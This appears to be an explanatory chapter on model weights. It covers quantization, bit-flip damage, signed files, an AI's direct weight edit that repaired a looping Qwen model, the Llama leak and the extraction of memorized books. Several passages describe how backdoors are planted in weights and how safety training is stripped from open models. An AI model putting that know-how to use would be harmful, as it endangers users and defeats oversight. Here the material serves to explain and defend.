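Quantization changes nearly every weight in a model at once, and yet the model usually keeps working. In the simplest method, 4 bits give sixteen codes, from 0 to 15, which the program spreads evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in a group. If a group's weights run from −0.6 to 0.9, the step between neighbouring values is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. To store a weight of 0.37, the program computes

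(0.37 + 0.6) / 0.1 = 9.7

and rounds the result to 10. When the model runs, code 10 turns back into −0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the weight has changed by 0.03.

Errors of this kind are positive about as often as negative, so they largely cancel. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of 1 and each weight is off by about 0.03 in a random direction, the sum is typically off by about 0.03 × √1,000 ≈ 0.95. If all the errors had the same sign, the sum would be off by about 30. In terms of the formula, when few directions are steep, random errors fall mostly along flat ones.

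One very large weight can make rounding too coarse for the rest of its group. If the largest weight in the example were 8.4 instead of 0.9, the step would be 0.6. The weight of 0.37 would then become 0.6, and every weight between −0.3 and 0.3 would become 0. Quantization programs usually reduce this effect by rounding weights in small groups of 64 or 128, each with its own scaling factor. Yu and colleagues instead clipped outlying weights to a narrower range before rounding, then restored only the super weight to its exact value. With this change, accuracy fell less as the groups got larger. Two widely used methods already protected the super weight before anyone had identified it. AWQ enlarges important weights before rounding, and in Llama-7B it enlarged the super weight 12-fold. SqueezeLLM keeps 0.05% of the weights at 2 bytes, always including the super weights.

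Activations can be rounded too, which makes the arithmetic faster. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reduced the weights and activations of Llama-7B to 8 bits, and perplexity rose from 5.68 to 5.83. Keeping the single massive activation exact brought it down to 5.74.

Four-bit weights have since become common enough that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with them in mind, but models still differ in what they tolerate. *Finer is Better (with the Right Scaling)* (2026) reports an experiment that set small weights and activations to zero without rounding anything else. This harmed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B less than IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, which relies more on small values. Several of Qwen's layers also contain many small values, but losing them did little harm. A developer therefore has to test the quantized model and can't choose a format from the sizes of the weights alone.

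### When one bit changes

A hardware error can change a weight far more than rounding does. In bfloat16, the 2-byte format described earlier, a normal number is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of an error depends on which of the 16 bits it flips:

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 |
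| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent from 126 to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Multiplying it by any activation that isn't extremely small then gives a number far larger than everything else in the layer. Nearly all the weights in a language model lie between −2 and 2, where this bit is 0, so the same error would turn almost any of them into an enormous number or an invalid one.

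In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured the damage from a single bit flip in five image-recognition models running on an Nvidia A6000 graphics chip. The models used FP16, another 2-byte format, in which flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. One such flip cut average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, roughly what guessing among 1,000 kinds of image would give. Flipping a fraction bit instead lowered average accuracy by 0.02 percentage points at most. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The damage did not require a super weight, because the flip could turn an ordinary weight into a far more extreme one.

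Lin and colleagues assumed that the chip's error-correcting code was off, as it is by default on the A6000. This code stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair a single flipped bit. Turning it on takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Many data-centre chips have such correction built in.

A bit flip can do less damage to a 4-bit weight, because all sixteen codes stand for values within the range of its group. Code 10 in the earlier example is 1010 in binary. Flipping its highest bit gives 0010, or code 2, which turns 0.4 into −0.4. That is a large error for one weight, but far smaller than 10³⁸. However, a flip in the group's scaling factor would change every weight in the group.

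### Deliberate changes and signed files

Weights are sensitive in the security sense partly because someone could plant a backdoor in them, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2026, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed that an attacker can plant a lasting backdoor by making small changes to the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In one controlled experiment, the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

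In a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.02% would be 1.4 million weights, far more than a handful of super weights but still a tiny part of the file. Random errors in so few weights would probably go unnoticed, since models tolerate quantization, which alters nearly every weight. But someone can choose changes that together have a strong effect on one rare kind of input and almost none on ordinary text. A model with such a backdoor may therefore pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

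In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia advise organizations to "establish provenance before behavior". Before testing a model, they should check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published. The developer's program computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The user's program computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single bit in 2 TB of weights gives a completely different hash, so the check detects a flipped fraction bit as reliably as it detects a backdoor. If a model has no signature, the companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

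A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it, but not that the weights were harmless then. If the training data introduced a backdoor, or a dishonest employee added one before release, the developer would sign the weights with the backdoor in them. Users can seldom investigate this because most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also sign the new version, and that signature shows who published it but not whether its safety training survived. If a thief obtains the secret key, a valid signature no longer reliably shows who signed the file.

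The check also covers only the file on disk. If a bit flips after the weights have been loaded into memory, the file doesn't change and its signature remains valid. The same weights can also behave differently on different machines. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CertiK, in which a specially trained Qwen model answered a greeting normally on a cloud server but opened the calculator program on an Apple laptop. The two machines treat extremely small numbers differently, and the model's training had made its behaviour depend on that difference. Both had loaded identical weights, so a signature would have been valid on both. An organization that tests a model on one kind of machine and runs it on another could miss such a backdoor even if its tests included the prompt that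 triggers it.

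## GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small Qwen model by changing its weights directly

A small, deliberate change to a model's weights can also repair it. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had greatly improved another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing 0.016% of its weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 800 million parameters and often repeated itself until it ran out of space for an answer. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the researchers' blog post, describes this and several other experiments. They use the term "weight-space programming" for a language model reading or writing a network's weights itself, without gradient descent.

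### What Astra had to work with

The experiments differ greatly in what Astra could see and do. In one, it received the 17,253 weights of a small network as plain text and had to name the game that the network played. It couldn't write code or run the network. To repair Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and tried out its changes on practice problems. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted the experiments by these conditions:

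| Task | Network's size | Python | Test runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | No | One recorded failure to look at | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play three video games | 20,000 | No | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
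| Name the language of a small transformer and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 correct |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 | Beat a trained network |
| Pick out a Gemma 3 model that flatters its users | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with the model's attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Attention patterns only | 3 of 3 correct |
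| Improve Qwen3.5 at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | 50 | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Yes | 50 | Failed |

Honnibal objects that the post presents these as one ability. Its summary begins with what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights" and moves straight to Qwen, so a reader could assume that the Qwen repair worked the same way. Only three experiments gave Astra nothing but raw numbers, and the largest of those networks had 172,000 weights. He argues that a single technique that worked on both a tiny game network and a real language model would suggest a deep grasp of weights, but the post's experiments used different techniques for the two. He is right, though his objection doesn't cast doubt on the Qwen scores. He also grants that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all these tasks.

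For the networks written from scratch, Astra received a game's rules and source code and had to print every weight in a single reply. The games were miniature versions of Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix that researchers use for testing. On Breakout, Astra's network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The PPO-trained networks scored higher on Seaquest, 89 to 53, and slightly higher on Asterix, 55 to 53.

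The Breakout comparison probably makes Astra look better than it should. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out that other researchers reached about 679 on the same game with a well-tuned version of PPO, although those researchers may have counted the score differently.

Astra's Breakout network is very different from a trained one, and it ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues found that only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and that it uses six of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, compared with about 0.08 for a typical weight in the PPO network, so its neurons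 switch fully on or off.

### Finding the loop

Small reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same few lines, and Qwen's model card includes a warning about this. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of the small Qwen model's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, adds that 85 of the first 96 test answers ended this way.

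The MIT team gave Astra a Python environment with Qwen's weights loaded, practice problems from two training sets, and a budget of 50 forward passes. Each pass covered a whole batch of problems or texts, so Astra could see far more than 50 answers. The team published the logs, and *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the search step by step.

Astra took 15 minutes to find the direction in which Qwen's residual stream shifts when the model loops. It first wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had one example of productive reasoning and one of the same reasoning caught in a loop. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream of every token at one layer. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get the loop direction, u.

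Next, Astra looked for the weights that push the stream in this direction. The output matrix of each MLP in Qwen has 3,584 columns, one for each neuron. A column holds the 1,024 numbers that its neuron adds to the stream, before the neuron's activation multiplies them. The dot product of a column with u, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how much that neuron pushes towards looping. Astra subtracted this part from the columns in layers 15 and 19, multiplied by a strength α, and tested various versions on practice problems:

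| Change in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The control, which disturbed the same two layers in a random direction, had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on the direction. But each test used a fresh batch of problems, so some of the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

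Astra settled on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to u on looping text. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours. It finalized the edit after about ten hours in total and spent its last 17 passes retesting it.

### What the edit changed

The MIT team then compared the original and the edited Qwen on three public tests, with the same settings for generating text:

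| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The original Qwen model finished only 7% of its MATH-500 answers, so it had little chance of scoring much higher than it did. After the edit it finished 67%, and most of those were correct. The sixfold rise in its score therefore seems to come largely from finishing more answers, not from a sixfold improvement in mathematical skill. The IFEval gain supports this, because a repair to mathematical skill alone would be unlikely to triple a score for following instructions.

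Barry tested both versions himself and got similar results on MATH-500, with 7.0% before the edit and 50.9% after it. But the size of the gain depends on how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

Astra failed with the same tools and budget on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most, according to IT之家. Takehi and colleagues concluded that changing weights this way can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but can't give it a new ability. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report on the post, relays a more specific reason: Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could correct.

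Their explanation is plausible, but two models are little evidence for a general rule. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, gives a mathematical reason why such a limit should exist. A layer computes its outputs from the activations that reach it, so if two problems produce the same activations there, changing only that layer's weights cannot make it respond to them differently.

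### A push along one direction

Astra's edit adds a very simple matrix to the MLP's output matrix W. The added matrix is written u·vᵀ, where v is a list with one number for each neuron. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v, so every column is a multiple of u. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank 1. If a is the list of the neurons' activations for one token, the edited matrix gives

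(W + u·vᵀ)a = Wa + u(v·a)

because multiplying vᵀ by a gives the dot product v·a, which is a single number. The layer still produces its old output, Wa, plus a push along u. The direction of the push is always the same, but its strength, v·a, depends on which neurons are active.

Take a layer with two neurons, a residual stream of two numbers, and u = (0.6, 0.8). The output matrix is

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
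|---|---|---|
| Weight to the stream's first number | 1 | 4 |
| Weight to the stream's second number | 3 | −3 |

The dot product of neuron 1's column with u is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so this neuron pushes towards looping. For neuron 2 it is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. To remove neuron 1's push completely, we set v = (−3, 0). The matrix u·vᵀ then has the rows (−1.8, 0) and (−2.4, 0), and adding it to W gives the rows (−0.8, 4) and (0.6, −3). Two tokens with different activations show what happens:

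| Activations a | Old output Wa | Strength v·a | Push u(v·a) | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (6, 3) | −6 | (−3.6, −4.8) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| (0, 1) | (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |

For the first token, the edit reduces the output's component along u from 6 to 0. For the second token, neuron 1 is inactive, so the edit changes nothing. An edit like this can therefore strongly affect looping text while barely affecting ordinary reasoning, if different neurons are active in the two cases.

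This example uses a strength of α = 1. Astra's final strength was 6, which would make v = (−18, 0). The first token's component along u would then go from 6 to 6 − 36 = −30, so the neuron would push away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it.

The published edit has this form. Astra replaced each chosen column w with w − α(u·w)u, so the matching entry of v is −α(u·w), and the entries for all other columns are zero. Changing 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers alters 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights, the number IT之家 reports, or 0.016% of 800 million. Barry counted only 130,188 weights that differ, perhaps because rounding erased the smallest changes.

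A rank-one LoRA adapter has the same form, but developers find its numbers with gradients. Researchers had also made rank-one edits to MLP output matrices before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used one, in a method called ROME, to change a single fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that models often failed to adjust other facts that follow from the new one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that a long series of edits eventually ruined the model.

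### Steering instead of editing

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, and leaves its weights unchanged. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) cites one such method, ReFT, that can match LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer adjustable numbers. Barry reports that a steering vector does the same job as Astra's edit.

A simple steering vector and the edit both add a multiple of u, but the steering vector adds the same amount at every token, while the edit adds an amount that depends on the activations. In the example, adding −6u would reproduce the edit's effect on the first token, but it would also move the second token, which the edit doesn't change, from (4, −3) to (0.4, −7.8). The two methods are identical only if v·a is the same for every token. A model may still perform equally well with either if the extra pushes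 during productive reasoning do no harm.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which steering can replicate fine-tuning. The equivalence is first-order, meaning it treats the effect of a change as a straight line, as the slopes in gradient descent do. It is most reliable for small changes, and reversing a column's push at five times its strength may be too large a change.

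Astra's edit is part of the weight file, so anyone who loads the file gets the repaired model, whereas a steering vector works only if the program running the model adds it at every token. All weight edits have this practical advantage, so it doesn't make Astra's a new kind of repair.

### Doing the search without Astra

Most of Astra's time went on choosing v by trial and error. Barry noticed that this choice is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer makes a quantity as small as possible while keeping to a list of linear conditions. He labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, recorded their activations in layers 15 and 19, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that met two conditions:

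- for looping tokens, v·a is at or below a chosen negative number, so that the push is strong enough
- for productive tokens, v·a stays close to zero

In the two-neuron example, suppose the token with activations (2, 1) is looping and needs a strength of −6 or lower, while the token with activations (0, 1) is productive and should have a strength near zero. The smallest solution is v = (−3, 0), the same edit as before. Using neuron 2 as well would increase the total size and disturb the productive token. Linear programs of this kind tend to set most entries to exactly zero, so the method selects which columns to change as well as how much to change them. With thousands of real tokens, no v satisfies every condition, so Barry's program adds a penalty for each violation.

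He limited the final edit to eight columns per layer. Each solution took about a minute on a graphics chip, and he tested the results on problems that he hadn't used for fitting:

| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
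| Linear program with u from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's u, the linear program matched Astra's results while changing an eighth as many weights. For the last row, Barry also found u without a language model, using a simple program to detect the repeated text, and the scores were only slightly lower. He still used the two layers Astra had chosen, and he knew from its work that a loop direction existed and that removing it helped. His method therefore replaces the eight-hour search but still depends on Astra's earlier diagnosis.

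Yao goes further and removes the language model from the process. His program measures the weights and activations, chooses among a few fixed types of edit, and cancels any edit that fails a test on separate data. When it had to choose the right type of repair by itself, it succeeded in 83.3% of cases, against 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion parameters and the same tools. To stop a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters from overthinking, the program changed only the row of the unembedding matrix for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. It added a vector perpendicular to the average activations from normal reasoning, so that the marker's logit would change as little as possible during such reasoning. But somebody had to design these types of edit in advance, whereas Astra worked out a suitable edit for Qwen from the fault itself.

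*WeightBench* (2026) reports less success with repairs made without such a search. It limits how many weights a language model may change and prevents it from finding edits by brute-force trial and error. Under those rules, models lacked the precision to patch large language models without serious damage elsewhere. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a test score may come from search rather than understanding. Astra's logs show some of both, since it formed a correct idea of the fault within minutes but then needed dozens of trials to turn that idea into specific numbers.

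Neel Nanda, who analysed the addition network described earlier, commented that Astra was surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research and that nothing "spooky" was going on. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks the ability probably emerged because Astra had learned from earlier experiments by people. These views fit the evidence best. Astra found u with a method familiar from research on steering, though it is new for a language model to carry out the whole investigation without help.

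### What the replication confirmed

Goworek and colleagues started their replication the day after the MIT post appeared and finished it in three days. They repeated the experiments on writing and reading small networks, but not the Qwen repair.

Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the MIT result. To rule out that Astra had memorized a network, the team made two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. A network Astra had written for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, although it often used up its output limit before producing any weights.

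Writing weights turned out to be a form of translation, from a strategy into numbers. Earlier models could write good strategies as Python code but failed to turn them into weights. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 301 on Asterix with a program and about 15 with a network. The researchers also had two models translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python from its weights alone, without running it. Both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

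The approach works much less well when there is no short program to translate. The networks Astra wrote to recognize handwritten digits, without access to any images, were right 49.6% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 96.7%. Even for games, a program usually does better than a network with written weights. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), language models wrote networks of a fixed design for 20 unpublished games. The best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts on new levels, while Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97% to 100%. The written weights were also very sensitive to small changes, since random noise the size of a single PPO training update eliminated most of the networks' success.

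Goworek and colleagues found that Astra named the right game 12 times out of 12 by reading the weights, but did no better than chance after they shuffled the weights within each matrix. Most of the information was in the first layer, where each weight corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. If an object never appears on a square, that input is always zero, so its weights get no gradient and keep their small starting values. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore give a rough map of where objects appear in the game, which a person can also see by plotting them.

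The team then trained networks on three games that the MIT experiment hadn't used. Astra recovered the layout of each board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player caught a mole by stepping on it. The player had to stand there and choose the action "do nothing". In another game, it described an object moving down past hazards towards a target, but missed that the target was firing the hazards.

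These gaps matter for finding backdoors like those in the previous section. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models with 190 million parameters, and poisoned one model in each pair so that it would write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra could read the weights as text but not run code. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had added them only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time.

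Astra misread the evidence even when it got a perfect score. It noticed that training had changed the embeddings of some very rare tokens in the poisoned model but not in the other, and took those tokens for the trigger. They had probably come from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. In a harder test, Astra did no better than chance at telling a harmless adapter from one with a backdoor. It never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model would do. The researchers ran most of these tests only a few times and had Astra and Opus 5.5 write most of the code, so the exact scores are provisional. They expect that an auditor with programming tools could do better, as Astra did when it repaired Qwen.

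## What people did with Meta's Llama weights once they had them

Astra could edit Qwen because Alibaba had published the model's weights. Meta's Llama models are a fuller example of what people can do with a model's weights. The first version's weights spread online in 2023 without Meta's permission, and Meta later gave away the weights of newer versions.

### The leak of March 2023

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of how the weights leaked, reports that Llama outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. Meta didn't publish the weights. Researchers at universities, companies, government agencies and non-profits could apply for them, and had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. According to Vice, Meta decided on each application separately and said that the restrictions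 were meant to prevent misuse.

The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March, as The Verge Today reported, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the public forum 4chan. BitTorrent lets people download a file in pieces from the computers of others who already have it. The four models together have 118 billion weights, which take up about 236 gigabytes at 2 bytes each.

Users soon put copies of the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and Meta asked the sites to remove them. In a copyright notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about a project on GitHub, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 copies of it. Such notices work against websites, but they did nothing about the files on people's own drives, and BitTorrent has no central copy to delete.

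In June, United States senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risks of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). They thought Meta's checks on applicants had been minimal, and complained that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to the press release accompanying the letter, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). Meta could have made the checks stricter, but a single approved applicant who shared the files was enough to defeat them.

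### A chatbot for less than $600

On 10 March, a week after the link appeared, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran Llama on a MacBook. It stored each weight in about four bits, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 4. The computer has to read every weight from memory once to produce a token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can run. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second can read a 4-gigabyte file 25 times per second, so it can produce at most 25 tokens per second. Another programmer got the model to run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, where it took about ten seconds per token.

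Like other pretrained models, Llama did not reliably follow instructions. On 13 March, Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest Llama model that they had fine-tuned to do so. They gave 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost less than $100.

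Those three hours on eight chips come to 24 chip-hours, whereas Meta reported using 82,432 to pretrain the same model on the same kind of chip. Nearly all the information in Alpaca's weights came from Meta's training, and the Stanford team paid only for the last step. In a blind comparison, the project's student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and consisted mostly of short, everyday requests. Alpaca also made confident mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania.

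The Stanford team soon took its public demonstration offline because of hosting costs and false answers. It had already published the data and training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work. Within days, another programmer had done so with a LoRA adapter, on a single gaming graphics chip.

### What Meta changed afterwards

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it stopped choosing who could have the weights and let anyone who accepted the licence download them. Businesses could use the model commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released.

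Meta replaced Llama with its Muse models in April 2026, and in August it released one of them, Muse Glimmer, with open weights. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a person close to Meta said that the company assesses the capabilities of its open models before release and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk, unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. If the assessment is wrong, Meta can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

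### Running a model without its developer

Unlike a hosted model, a downloaded copy sends nothing back to its developer. The companies that publish open-weight models therefore "have no idea how they're being used", as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) puts it. Licences usually forbid harmful uses, but the developer can act only on violations it discovers.

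The developer can't update a downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the faulty one. This permanence also has advantages. A hospital that has tested a model for a particular task can keep using exactly that model, whereas a hosted service may replace its model at short notice. Yu and colleagues could still search Llama-7B for its super weight in 2024, after Meta had released two newer generations.

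Most people would have to rent chips to use a model as large as Kimi K3, and the company renting them out could close the account of a customer who misused the model. But it would first have to notice the misuse, and another company might accept the same customer.

### Removing the safeguards

Developers train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes some of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, reports that in a May 2026 test, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 within minutes. The altered models responded to requests about making a biological weapon and building malware to steal credit card data, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse.

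A response may be wrong or useless, especially on a subject as difficult as biological weapons, so the test is better evidence that the safeguards are weak than that these two models are dangerous. But it suggests that developers should judge the risk of an open-weight model by what it can do without its refusals.

Removing safeguards is cheap for much the same reason that building Alpaca was. A model gets its knowledge from the long pretraining phase and learns to refuse in a much shorter phase after that. Refusal training largely teaches the model when to withhold its knowledge, and leaves most of that knowledge in the weights. Removing the safeguards used to take time and expertise, but Michigan Public reports that it became much easier and more popular in the months before May 2026. Only one person has to do the work, because others can download the altered copy.

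Researchers at the University of Waterloo tested a range of open-weight models against many kinds of tampering and found significant weaknesses. Their laboratory's director, Rambhatla, points out in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that closed models may have similar weaknesses. Users sometimes trick hosted models into answering requests they should refuse. A developer that notices can correct its hosted model for everyone at once, but it cannot undo tampering with a downloaded copy.

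### Reading out a memorized book

Weights can also contain recognizable pieces of the training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 models. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would write exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

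p = p1 × p2 × … × p50

The product is tiny unless the model gives every token a probability close to 1. If each token has a probability of 0.5, p is less than one in a quadrillion. At 0.9 it is about 0.5%, and at 0.99 it is 61%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. They tested a passage starting at every tenth character of each book, then calculated the share of the book's characters that were in at least one extractable passage.

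The share was 96.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives the results at stricter thresholds for that book and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The researchers knew that all three models had trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both novels.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
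|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

To check that a model couldn't reach such probabilities by guessing well, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every passage had a probability more than a trillion times smaller than the 0.1% threshold.

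Each of these tests supplied 50 tokens of the original text, so they don't show that someone could extract the whole book. In another experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, inserting the next chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

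*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but most of the models had memorized hardly any of most of the books. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Popular books are probably memorized more because parts of them appear on many websites and so recur in the training data. Training choices also affect memorization. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% to 6% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size.

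Cooper and colleagues could do all this because they had the weights. One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in a passage, so they didn't need to keep generating text until a one-in-a-thousand answer appeared. The operator of a hosted model can hide these probabilities and block long quotations.

### How much a weight can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the most a model can memorize. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Identifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

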